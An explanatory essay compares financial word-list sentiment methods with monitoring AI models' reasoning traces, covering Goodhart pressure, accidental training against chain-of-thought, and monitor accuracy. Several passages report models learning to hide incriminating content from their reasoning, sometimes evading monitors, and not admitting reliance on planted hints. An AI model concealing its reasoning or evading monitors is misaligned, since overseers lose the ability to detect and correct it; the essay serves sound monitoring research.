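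Cao and colleagues also analysed 43,462 recordings of earnings calls with software that rates the emotion in a voice. Managers sounded more positive at companies with more machine downloads, by 0.28 standard deviations for each standard deviation of downloads. The analysis has no before-and-after comparison, so the link could reflect some other difference between the companies.

More recent evidence on wording aimed at machines is weak. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As*, accounting professor Keren Bar-Hava describes asking ChatGPT and Gemini to rate 80 discussion sections from 20 large companies for machine-friendly writing. The ratings rose steadily between 2021 and 2024. The sample is small and has no comparison group, and polished corporate prose may look machine-friendly even when it wasn't written for machines.

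### When AI writes the script

Wording can also change because a language model wrote the text. Irons (2025), in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, ran two commercial AI detectors on company disclosures from before and after the release of GPT-4 in early 2023. AI-like text rose significantly in the prepared remarks on earnings calls, but not in managers' answers to questions. Detectors make mistakes, but those mistakes should have affected both parts of the call. Managers can use a language model much more easily to draft a speech than to answer an analyst live.

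The AI-like text had a more positive tone, less uncertainty and more statements about the future than the rest. Part of this difference may come from which companies used AI, since AI-like text was more common at smaller and younger ones. It may also come from the detectors, if they tend to classify smooth, confident prose as AI-written.

If the difference is real, it could affect a word count more than deliberate avoidance did. Uncertainty words made up 0.67% of executives' presentations before these tools existed. Suppose they make up 0.50% of AI-written text, and 40% of a presentation is AI-written. The share of uncertainty words would fall to 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.50 ≈ 0.60%, a drop of about 10%, even if the executive was as unsure as before.

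Irons also found that tone was more strongly associated with share returns in text that did not look AI-written. This suggests that investors learn less from the tone of AI-like text, perhaps because that tone reflects the software's default style more than the manager's judgement.

*More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, is more favourable to AI-written text. It also finds that such text is more positive in tone, but that companies using it had larger share-price responses to their earnings and analysts made smaller forecast errors. The benefits were greater when the chief executive's own style was unclear. The two studies may be compatible, because a language model could explain a company's results more clearly while making the tone less revealing.

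The study also found that managers with stronger motives to mislead investors relied less on AI-generated text. They may prefer to choose every word themselves, or may worry that AI-generated text will make a problem too plain. Either way, low uncertainty scores in AI-written remarks are poor evidence that a manager is hiding something.

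## Would a model's reasoning change if its words were counted?

Companies with many machine readers seem to have dropped some listed words because they expected to gain from it. More generally, a measure stops being a good one once people have a reason to aim at it. Economists call this problem *Goodhart's law*, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in his 1975 work on economic policy.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, illustrate Goodhart's law with school admissions. Pupils from homes with many books tend to do well, so a school might choose pupils by counting the books in their homes. But parents who learn of the rule can cheaply buy books that nobody in the home reads.

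### When is a change of wording worth it?

Hardt and colleagues turn this into a game with two players. The scorer publishes a rule, *f*, that gives +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". The person being scored has true features *x* and presents features *y*, chosen to maximize

**f(y) − c(x, y)**

where c(x, y) is the cost of changing *x* into *y*. Moving from rejection to acceptance raises *f* by 2, so the change is worth making only if it costs less than 2. The scorer wants a rule that is still right about the original *x* after everyone has made their best move.

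Sometimes the scorer can raise the threshold. Suppose the school wants homes with at least 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.04. A family will buy up to 49 books, because 50 would cost 2, which is all that admission is worth. If the school asks for 149 books, only families that started with at least 100 will reach the target. The rule is accurate again, but a family with 100 books now has to buy 49 it doesn't want. The scorer also has to know what a change costs. For some kinds of cost, even a close approximation to the best rule is too hard to compute.

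Keeping the rule secret is not a reliable alternative, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. Cao and colleagues make the same point about investors' programs. They also cite anecdotal reports that some companies run draft disclosures through algorithms to see how they will score.

A company's gain from its wording varies with the score instead of jumping from −1 to +1. The company picks the wording *w* that maximizes G(w) − C(w), the gain minus the cost. Suppose a company worth $1 billion uses *termination* 20 times in a 50,000-word report. Replacing it with *end* would lower the share of negative words by 0.04 percentage points. In Loughran and McDonald's 2011 data, each extra percentage point of negative words was associated with a four-day return about 0.2 percentage points lower. If the managers believe the words caused the lower returns, they will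 expect the change to raise the return by 0.008 percentage points, worth $80,000 to shareholders. Having a lawyer check the change might cost $5,000, so they would make it.

Now suppose the word is *misstatement* and the substitute is *difference*. The gain from replacing it is still $80,000. But if the euphemism raises the chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit by 0.2 percentage points, the expected cost is $100,000, so the managers keep *misstatement*. The word's accuracy affects their choice only through that cost. A word list should therefore stay most reliable for words that writers would lose the most by replacing, much as a spammer can't remove the link from a message without defeating its purpose.

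### Managers and models compared

The same questions can be asked about a model, but the answers are different.

| | Manager writing a 10-K | Model writing a reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the list | Must read it, hear of it or infer it | Needs none, though published lists are probably in its training text |
| What brings a reward | A higher share price, cheaper loans, perhaps a bonus | During training, usually a right final answer |
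| Cost of changing a word | Lawyers' time, and legal risk if the new word misleads | Almost none, unless writing down the doubt helps the model find an error |
| What favors the truth | Securities law, auditors and personal certification | The need to get the answer right, and the developer's choices about training |

The model is under less pressure to be truthful, because training that rewards only the final answer doesn't penalize a misleading trace that ends in the correct answer.

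The effect of removing a word from a model's reasoning depends on what the word does there. If a model writes "wait" out of habit, it can drop the word without harm, but if it writes "wait" and then rechecks a sum, losing the recheck could make its answer wrong. Training that penalized the word would therefore tend to remove the habitual uses first, which might make the remaining ones more informative for a while.

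### Change without intent

The main difference is that a manager has to learn about the list and decide to respond, while training can shift a model's wording whenever wording affects the reward. This shift requires no knowledge of the list or intent to avoid it.

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, give an approximation for one small training step. For two traces A and B written for the same question,

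**new odds of A over B = old odds × exp[η(r_A − r_B)]**

where r_A and r_B are the rewards and η is the size of the step. Suppose A and B reach the same right answer, but B hedges. If the reward depends only on the answer, the two rewards are equal and the odds don't change. If a word counter takes 0.1 off B's reward and η is 1, each step multiplies the odds by 1.105. After 20 such steps, a model that began by writing the two equally often would write A about seven times as often as B.

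*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an unintended change in models' answers, though not in their reasoning traces. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

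The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. During training, however, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks later training on the model's own outputs may have reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used words like "goblin" even more than GPT-5.4 because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

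People noticed the shift because *goblin* is a rare word. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary on the episode, argues that most such shifts will be harder to see because they won't involve a single searchable noun. A 20% rise in *perhaps*, for example, probably wouldn't bother anyone. OpenAI's search also ran into the familiar problem of misclassification. *Raccoon* and *pigeon* were part of the habit, but most uses of *frog* were legitimate.

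Counting words in a model's reasoning puts no pressure on that reasoning unless the count is used in training, selection or the prompt. A developer can run a counter over millions of finished traces without changing the next one. The count enters selection if the developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one that hedges least, or discards traces with high counts before training on the rest. Either choice favors wording that keeps the count low, even if the count is not part of the reward.

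A model told that its words are counted would need some control over its reasoning text to respond. OpenAI has described models' limited control as "reassuring for AI safety", but this limit is weakening. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and changing a few hedges is presumably easier.

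A model's wording can change even if the count is kept separate. Models trained to reason at length expressed doubt three to seven times as often as other models, for reasons unrelated to any word counter. A monitor's designer who avoids adding pressure on the wording still can't remove the pressures already there.

### Training a model to express doubt

Some researchers change uncertainty language on purpose. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a special marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. They set the rewards as follows:

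| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0 |

These numbers give the marker a definite meaning. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score is 3.5p with the marker and 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2 without it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average score when *p* is below about 57%. Ordinary training text sets no such threshold for the word *perhaps*.

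Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the trained model finished with a properly formatted answer 99.9% of the time, up from 58.9%, which could explain part of the gain. The first marker could appear anywhere in the response, so it often came early enough for another program to look up the missing fact.

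The same rewards could also have made the marker routine. At 28.5% accuracy, a model that used the marker in every response would earn about 1.0 on average (3.5 × 0.285), while one that never used it would earn about zero. A model that couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would therefore learn to add the marker to everything, like the legal notice on an earnings release. Guo and colleagues subtract points when the marker appears more than twice in a response, but this doesn't prevent a model from using it once every time. Their model didn't add the marker to everything, since about 41% of its wrong answers had none.

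They also trained a model to state its confidence as a number after it had answered. If the stated confidence is *p*, the reward is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the average reward is

**q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²**

which is highest when p = q, so honesty pays best. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 by saying 60% and 0.27 by saying 90%. After training, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 38 percentage points to 5, and accuracy hardly changed.

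This reward doesn't depend on the wording of the trace, but each update changes the probability of the whole trace, so the hedges may shift anyway. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, largely avoid this problem by having the model answer the question first and estimate its uncertainty in a separate step. In that second step, the model receives the question and its finished answer, writes some reasoning about its uncertainty, and gives a number. The reward scores only that number, by comparing it with a target based on how much the model's answers vary when it answers repeatedly. The developer can switch on the extra training only for the second step, so it need not affect the original reasoning.

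On trivia questions, this method reduced the calibration error from 42.0% to 7.2%. On school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the error fell from 32.2% to 3.2%. A reward based only on whether each answer was right reduced the error to 15.7% on trivia but raised it slightly on mathematics, to 33.3%. Trained expressions of confidence can therefore be informative on one subject and misleading on another, so a monitor would need to check them on each.

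Other researchers reward the reasoning process itself. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the best explanation for a set of observations. One third of the reward was for the right answer, one for accounting for the observations, and one for reasoning from the evidence to the explanation rather than the reverse. A language-model judge read the trace to score the last two.

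The researchers left uncertainty words out of the reward because a model could raise its score by hedging excessively without reasoning any better. They measured them only afterwards, with a different judge. One 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.87 uncertainty markers per trace before training, 0.92 after training on right answers alone, and 1.37 after training with the full reward.

Salimi and colleagues interpret the rise of more than half in hedging words as the model learning to acknowledge uncertainty. That is plausible, since the trained model also compared more explanations, which is hard to do without words like *likely*. But the counts are per trace, so longer traces could account for some of the rise. The average also doesn't show whether the extra hedges appeared where the model was more likely to be wrong. Whatever the cause, a word-list monitor set up on the original model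 would have recorded a jump in "uncertainty" even though the model's accuracy had improved on every test.

The results of Guo and colleagues and Jenane and colleagues suggest that expressions of doubt become more informative when the reward ties them to something outside the text, such as whether the answer is right. If a model were rewarded simply for hedging, it would get the same reward for a justified doubt as for an empty one, and empty doubts are easier to produce.

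### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

Researchers have found that training a model against a monitor can remove the visible signs of bad behavior without removing the behavior. This is the main reason to keep reasoning traces out of the reward, even though a reward based on the trace, like the one in *CEDAR-GRPO*, can improve performance.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced tests of how easily monitors can use a model's reasoning, including how this changes with more reinforcement learning. By September 2026, OpenAI was calling preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research, in a document that also reported a decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

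OpenAI disclosed that in some training runs, it accidentally let the language models that graded its newer models see those models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had little effect and has built a system to detect such errors automatically.

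Redwood mostly agreed, partly because of experiments in which OpenAI put pressure on properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. Various amounts of training failed to change these properties, and all but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accidental exposure had. Small amounts of accidental pressure may therefore leave hedging largely intact, whereas the sevenfold shift calculated earlier assumes a penalty that applies consistently at every step. Redwood warned, however, that other properties may change faster, and that an effect too weak for OpenAI's tests to detect could still matter over a very long training run.

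Anthropic has had similar problems. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the largest, citing Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). A technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected a smaller part of Opus 4.6's training. According to a summary by the brokerage Webull, Anthropic later estimated that at least 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were exposed, and introduced controls meant to bring this below 0.1%.

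Even with perfect controls, training could still change the reasoning indirectly. Redwood Research points out that rewards for final answers can also affect the reasoning, and that new models sometimes learn from the outputs of older ones, including their acquired habits. It considers both effects plausibly more important than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. If a developer rewards confident-sounding answers, for example, hedges might disappear from the reasoning too.

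## When does a trained classifier or language model read better than a word list?

A fixed word list can't adapt when companies or models change how they write. Since 2013, finance researchers have tried to improve on fixed lists by relying more on data. They first used share prices to weight the words and later to choose them, and they now use language models that process whole sentences.

### Letting share prices weight the words

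Jegadeesh and Wu kept the existing word lists but gave every word its own weight. A document's score is

**scoreᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼ × Fᵢⱼ ÷ aᵢ**

where Wⱼ is the weight of word *j*, Fᵢⱼ is how often it appears in document *i*, and aᵢ is the document's total number of words. They estimated the weights by relating share returns around past 10-K filings to the frequency of each word. A word that went with large price falls got a strongly negative weight, and a word that went with no particular price movement got a weight near zero.

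They used 45,860 10-Ks filed between 1995 and 2010, and left out financial companies because words such as *risk* are often neutral in their filings. Among the most common words, the most negative were *unresolved*, *unsuccessful*, *discourage*, *unauthorized* and *insufficient*. The weighted scores were significantly related to returns for both positive and negative words, whereas earlier methods had little success with positive words.

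Jegadeesh and Wu also removed half of the words from their list at random, and the results didn't change significantly. When a document contains hundreds of listed words, errors in their weights tend to cancel out. A reasoning trace may contain only a handful, so a missing word could matter much more.

Weighting can also correct for words that don't belong on a list. Jegadeesh and Wu combined the Loughran-McDonald lists, the Harvard dictionary and 400 words from a psychological study. They used returns to determine which words were good or bad news, so they didn't have to judge in advance whether *tax* is negative.

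### Learning the words as well

Ke, Kelly and Xiu (2021), in *Predicting Returns with Text Data*, started without a list. Their program learns from Dow Jones news articles in three steps:

1. For each word, it calculates the share of articles containing the word that coincided with a rise in the company's share price. About half of all articles do, so a word well above that share counts as positive and a word well below it as negative. The program ignores rare words.
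2. It estimates how often each chosen word would appear in a completely positive article and in a completely negative one.
3. It scores a new article by finding the mixture of the two that best fits the article's words, then pulls the score towards neutral because most news is neutral.

Suppose the list has only two words, *beat* and *shortfall*. *Beat* makes up 80% of the listed words in a completely positive article and 20% in a completely negative one. If a new article uses *beat* three times and *shortfall* twice, *beat* makes up 60%. The best mixture is two-thirds positive, since (2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 60%. The last adjustment would then move the score somewhat closer to one half.

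Ke and colleagues tested the scores on articles from 2004 to 2020, always using a program trained on earlier years. Each day they bought the 50 shares with the most positive news and bet against the 50 with the most negative. They did the same with the Loughran-McDonald positive and negative lists, with weights learned by Jegadeesh and Wu's method, and with scores from RavenPack, a company that sells them to investors. The table gives the annualized *Sharpe ratio* (the average return divided by its standard deviation) before trading costs.

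| Scoring method | Average daily return, equal amounts in each share | Sharpe ratio, equal amounts | Sharpe ratio, more in larger companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned words | 0.32% | 4.21 | 1.24 |
| RavenPack | 0.19% | 3.26 | 0.73 |
| Jegadeesh-Wu weights | 0.21% | 2.92 | 0.79 |
| Loughran-McDonald lists | 0.15% | 2.32 | 0.86 |

The learned words did best in every column. But the Loughran-McDonald lists came second, ahead of the commercial product and the learned weights, when more of the money went into large companies. The lists were at a disadvantage because Loughran and McDonald built them for annual reports and the test used news.

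The hand-picked lists also contained information that the learned words did not capture. After Ke and colleagues adjusted for the learned-word strategy and standard risk factors, the Loughran-McDonald strategy still earned 0.10% a day, down from 0.15% before the adjustment. Splitting the money equally among all four methods raised the Sharpe ratio to 5.28.

Adding two-word phrases didn't help. The researchers gave the program 56,812 phrases to choose from, and it picked sensible ones such as "fall short", but the Sharpe ratio of the equal-weighted portfolio fell from 4.21 to 4.07. So some context may not improve a particular prediction, even if a reader would need it to understand the sentence.

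### From words to sentences

*Disclosure Sentiment* (Frankel, Jennings and Lee, 2022) compared dictionaries with several kinds of machine learning and got the best results from a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. One tree might first split documents by whether they contain *decline*, then split those that do by whether they also contain *temporary*. The second word can therefore change what the first one predicts, which is impossible when a program only adds up word counts.

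The random forest's advantage over the word lists was modest for earnings press releases. In the *Online Appendix* to the paper, the researchers used 5,000 trees and analysed 177,900 releases from 2004 to 2019. A regression with the random forest's score explained 4.49% of the variation in two-day returns, compared with 4.23% for the Loughran-McDonald score and 4.03% for the Harvard score. All three regressions also included other variables, such as the size of the earnings surprise. The gap was wider in the size of the associated returns. A score one standard deviation higher went with a return about 0.7 percentage points higher for the random forest, 0.5 for Loughran-McDonald and 0.2 for Harvard.

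On earnings calls, machine learning improved on the Loughran-McDonald word lists by more than those lists had improved on Harvard's. For 10-Ks, the Loughran-McDonald score explained returns only in the years the 2011 paper covered, while machine learning also explained them in other years. One possible reason is that companies avoided the listed words. Another is that the original result was partly specific to those years.

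All these comparisons measure how well a method predicts share prices. Huang, Wang and Yang instead tested FinBERT against human judgement. FinBERT was trained first on financial text and then on sentences from analysts' reports that researchers had labelled positive, negative or neutral.

According to the abstract in HKUST's *Congratulations to Prof. Allen HUANG for the paper at Contemporary Accounting Research* (2023), FinBERT classified sentences substantially better than the Loughran-McDonald dictionary and five other machine-learning methods, including a random forest. Its main advantage was finding positive or negative sentences that the other methods labeled neutral. For example, "Margins came in below last year's" is bad news but has no obviously negative word for a dictionary to count. Compared with FinBERT, the other methods also understated the informativeness of earnings calls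 by at least 18%.

FinBERT is small and old by current standards. Hartley's 2025 test on newspaper articles used newer models, and the best of them also far outperformed keywords. But better models don't remove companies' incentive to change their text, since those with many machine readers seem to have adjusted their wording for BERT too.

### What word lists still offer

Anyone can inspect a word list. Loughran and McDonald objected in 2016 that some machine-learning methods are hard to replicate because they depend on thousands of unpublished rules. That objection applies to a forest of 5,000 decision trees, and even more to a language model, but not to the program by Ke and colleagues, which produces a short list of words with weights.

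A word counter also always returns a number, and it returns the same one every time it runs on the same text. When Yeadon and colleagues tested eight language models as monitors of physics solutions, they could remove most of the randomness from seven. The provider of the eighth, Kimi K3, fixed the setting that controls randomness, so its results are a single random draw. Another monitor, Fable 5, gave no usable verdict on three of the 237 solutions despite several attempts.

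A ready-made word list needs no labelled examples. In an earlier version of *Predicting Returns with Text Data*, Ke, Kelly and Xiu (2019) acknowledge that this saves fitting a model to each new collection of text. They compare using such a list to applying an old study's estimates to new documents, which is safe only if those estimates still fit. Labelled examples of deception and other misconduct are scarce, which makes this advantage more valuable for monitoring AI but harder to verify.

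Finally, learned words are fitted to the outcome under test, unlike a hand-picked list, so they need testing on new data, such as the later years that Ke and colleagues used. Learned lists can also be unstable. *Auditor* came out negative every time in the 2019 version of their paper, but not in the 2021 version, which used more recent data. The Loughran-McDonald score's failure outside its original years suggests that even hand-picking doesn't fully prevent overfitting.

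### How often do judges make mistakes?

A monitor can fail by raising false alarms or by missing real cases. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, and *recall* is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. If 20 of 100 traces contain a problem and the monitor flags 10 traces, 8 of them correctly, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) examined whether models admit to using a hint. They added a line to a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, then looked at cases where the model switched to that answer. They decided against searching the trace for *Stanford* or *professor* because a trace can mention a hint without relying on it. For example, a model may mention the hint to reject it, or while checking an answer it has already reached.

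They therefore used a language model, gpt-oss-20b, to judge whether each trace contained an explicit statement that the hint had influenced the answer. They labelled 100 cases by hand to check this judge and a second one, GPT-4o. The counts below are derived from the published percentages, as is GPT-4o's recall, which the paper doesn't state.

| | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Real admissions found | 5 | 4 |
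| Real admissions missed | 11 | 12 |
| False alarms | 9 | 1 |
| Other traces correctly passed | 75 | 83 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 87% |
| Precision | 36% | 80% |
| Recall | 31% | 25% |

Accuracy is misleading here because only 16 of the 100 traces contained an admission. A judge that always answered "no" would have been 84% accurate, better than gpt-oss-20b. GPT-4o raised far fewer false alarms than gpt-oss-20b but found no more of the real admissions. These figures are rough because there were so few admissions, and both judges are well behind current models, but a judge still needs testing as much as a word list does.

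Small error rates also add up when a judge reads many traces. Zaman and Srivastava generated repeated answers to the same question and estimated the chance that at least one trace would admit to using the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model, that chance approached 90% after 16 attempts with the professor hint. But gpt-oss-20b wrongly flagged 9 of the 84 traces without an admission, or 11%. If its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one of 16 such traces 84% of the time (1 − 0.893¹⁶). Two other kinds of hint produced little or no rise for most models, so false alarms can't have been this common everywhere, but they could still have been common in traces that mentioned the professor.

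The researchers had rejected a word search, but it was useful for checking the judge. They worried that the judge had missed admissions, which would have undermined their argument that a trace can reflect a model's reasoning without admitting to the hint. They therefore repeated two tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions held. A word search is more reliable for ruling out a mention of the hint than for showing that the model relied on it, because a trace can contain *professor* even if the model didn't rely on the professor. The hint may still have influenced the answer when the trace never mentions it.

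### Can a monitor find a bad argument behind a right answer?

A harder test for a monitor is spotting a flawed argument whose conclusion looks acceptable. In September 2026, Yeadon and colleagues reported how well eight monitors found false steps in 237 physics solutions, about 45% of which contained one. The table shows the results for five of the monitors without an answer key. Precision is calculated from the paper's other figures. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and the share of sound solutions that the monitor passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

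| Monitor | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 73% | 94% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 78% | 0.80 |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 76% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 54% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 47% | 0.53 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest recall only because it flagged nearly every solution, and its precision was about the same as flagging all of them. Fable 5 did much better, but its precision depends on how common errors are. If only 1% of traces contained an error, and its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, about 16% of its flags would be correct.

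The eight monitors' balanced accuracy averaged 0.64 without the correct answer and 0.80 with it. Most of this improvement came from comparing each solution's final answer with the correct one. When a solution's answer was wrong, seeing the correct answer raised recall by 30 percentage points. For the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a false step, average recall was about 52% without the correct answer and 44% with it. This drop could be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the change: −20 to +3 points), but there was no sign of improvement.

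A program that only compared final answers, without reading the physics, would have scored 0.89, higher than the average monitor, but would have missed all 24. A benchmark that gives monitors the correct answer can therefore make them look good at checking arguments when they are mostly comparing final answers.

Some of the missed errors were minor. In eight of the 24 solutions, the model corrected the mistake or made it on a path it later abandoned, and in another 14 the mistake didn't affect the answer. Only two reached the right answer without a valid argument. In one of these, the model correctly said that a resonance frequency of a violin would fall, but its reason concerned the amplitude. The labels are also uncertain, since the physicists and a separate AI review agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error.

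Nobody seems to have run a hedge counter on these solutions. It would probably do badly on the violin example, because the false reason can be stated without any sign of doubt.

### When to count, when to read and when to do both

Counting words works well for questions about the text itself, such as whether a name appears or whether a model uses *wait* more often than it did last month. It also works well for averages over many documents, where individual mistakes can cancel out, as they did in the keyword index of policy uncertainty.

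A monitor has to read the trace when the question is how parts of the trace relate to each other, such as whether a doubt was resolved, whether the model relied on a hint, or whether one step follows from another. The choice of monitor then matters a great deal, because the weakest ones in the physics test were barely better than guessing.

Using a word list to decide which traces a judge reads saves computing but loses recall. Suppose 1% of a million traces contain an error, and a word list flags 60% of those and 20% of the rest. It sends 204,000 traces to a judge with Fable 5's error rates. If the two make independent mistakes, the results are:

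| | Traces the judge reads | Errors found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1,000,000 | 7,260 | 38,600 | 16% | 73% |
| Word list, then judge | 204,000 | 4,360 | 7,700 | 36% | 44% |

The combination needs about a fifth of the reading and more than doubles precision, but it misses over half of the errors. That may be acceptable when the alternative is to leave most traces unread, or when the aim is to find examples for people to study. If a single missed case could do serious harm, the judge should read everything, and the word count is more useful as a second check. For example, a person might reasonably review a trace that the judge passes but that contains *guess* and *stuck*.

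## How should a word list for monitoring reasoning be built and tested?

None of the finance researchers wrote a procedure for monitoring AI reasoning. The steps below combine their experience with newer studies of traces.

1. Choose one target, such as wrong answers, because words that predict errors may reveal little about misconduct.
2. Collect traces from the same model and tasks that the list will monitor, because both affect which words appear and how often.
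3. Read the common words in context, because a few words decide the score and many have other meanings.
4. Fix the list before looking at which answers were right, because choosing words by outcome brings in words that only indicate a topic.
5. Set the threshold from that model's usual scores on that task, because a score that is normal for one model may be unusual for another.
6. Compare attempts at the same question, because the list may otherwise detect only hard questions.
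7. Have people read a random sample that includes unflagged traces, because flagged traces can't show what the list missed.
8. Date the list and repeat the checks after every model update, because training changes how a model uses words.

A hypothetical developer has 10,000 traces and wants to find the wrong answers but has no answer key. The developer's monitor flags every trace with more than 12 words from the list per 1,000 words.

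### The target and the traces

The words on the list should depend on what the monitor is meant to detect. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) aimed to stop models from reasoning at length about unanswerable questions. They compared traces for ordinary arithmetic problems with traces for versions missing a necessary fact. Their list of 102 keywords includes phrases such as "impossible to determine". A careless slip would not lead a model to write such phrases, so this list would work poorly for the hypothetical developer.

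A list can start from another model's vocabulary. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) concludes that one fixed list works across models. It gives the most frequent reflection words for three models, and six appear in all three sets: *wait*, *maybe*, *but*, *check*, *alternative* and *hmm*.

Some reasoning models, however, rarely write *wait*. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked the word through the training of many open models. QwQ-32B writes it about 4.4 times per 1,000 tokens, but OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B writes it only 0.2 times and opens sentences with *but* and *perhaps* instead. The paper also examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning alone, from starting models that lacked the word. Their accuracy rose by a median of 43 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 still almost never wrote *wait*, so a monitor built around that word would have almost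 nothing to count.

### Reading the words before seeing the answers

Loughran and McDonald reviewed words that appeared in at least 5% of filings. *SELFDOUBT* similarly considers only phrases of up to three words that appear in at least 9 of 90 traces from a model. A program then sorts the phrases into hedges and checks based on their similarity to known examples, without using information about which answers were right.

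The developer should also read a random sample of each word's uses. If only 15 of 50 sampled uses of *likely* express doubt and the rest state probabilities, the developer should remove the word from the list.

This reading matters most for words that appear often. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched for 17 reflection words and phrases in the output of a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. *Wait* made up about 97% of the matches, so the other 16 entries hardly affected the count. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that *wait* and "try again" often matched text that contained no real reflection, so the researchers kept their list short and used a language model as a second check. Both choices may have been right, because the second study examined responses that often wandered off topic.

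After this review, the developer should finalize the list before finding out which answers were wrong. If the test traces are new, a reasonable alternative is to follow Xie and colleagues, who let a program pick words by outcome (whether the question was answerable). They then dropped words with no clear link to uncertainty and tested the list on other sets of problems.

### Setting the threshold

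Xie and colleagues set the threshold by ranking ordinary traces, and the hypothetical developer can do the same. Suppose the developer will accept false alarms on 20% of right answers. The developer collects 99 traces with answers verified as right, ranks them by score, and uses the 80th lowest score, here 12, as the threshold.

A new trace that ends in a right answer to the same kind of question is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the original 99, so it has a 20% chance of scoring above the threshold. The method requires no examples of wrong answers, but the 20% figure is guaranteed only for traces like those 99.

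To test what happens when the questions change, Xie and colleagues set each model's threshold on school arithmetic problems, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate, and then applied it to four other sets of mathematics problems. They checked the trace every 250 tokens. The table gives averages over 12 models for their keyword rule and for a rule that simply stopped long traces.

| Test set | Keywords: false alarms | Keywords: unanswerable questions caught | Length: false alarms | Length: unanswerable questions caught |
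|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 5.4% | 71% | 4.5% | 32% |
| UMWP | 5.5% | 49% | 0.6% | 9% |
| MiP | 3.2% | 73% | 20.7% | 62% |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 2.6% | 75% | 12.9% | 40% |

Keywords did much better than length, and their false-alarm rate stayed close to the target or below it. This is the best evidence that a fixed list can work on new questions. But these rates are averages, and individual models can differ. For one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the keyword rule raised false alarms on 9% of answerable GSM-MC questions.

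Missing facts were also an easier target than wrong answers, because a model that detects a missing fact can report it but often doesn't detect its own mistakes. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found twice as much hedging on Humanity's Last Exam as on Omni-MATH, so a threshold for wrong answers may transfer less well between tasks.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 10% of the hypothetical developer's 10,000 answers are wrong, and that the list flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It then flags 600 of the 1,000 wrong answers and 1,800 of the 9,000 right ones, so only a quarter of the 2,400 flagged answers are wrong.

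If the model improves until only 1% of its answers are wrong, the same list does much worse:

| | 10% of answers wrong | 1% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 600 | 60 |
| False alarms | 1,800 | 1,980 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 25% | 2.9% |
| Wrong answers missed | 400 | 40 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 5.3% | 0.5% |

The list still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but there are now far more right answers for every wrong one, so more of its flags are false alarms. To make a quarter of the flags correct again while still catching 60% of the errors, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 1.8%.

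When errors are rare, the high accuracy of unflagged answers also exaggerates how much the list helps. At a 1% error rate, 99.5% of unflagged answers are right, compared with 99% of all answers.

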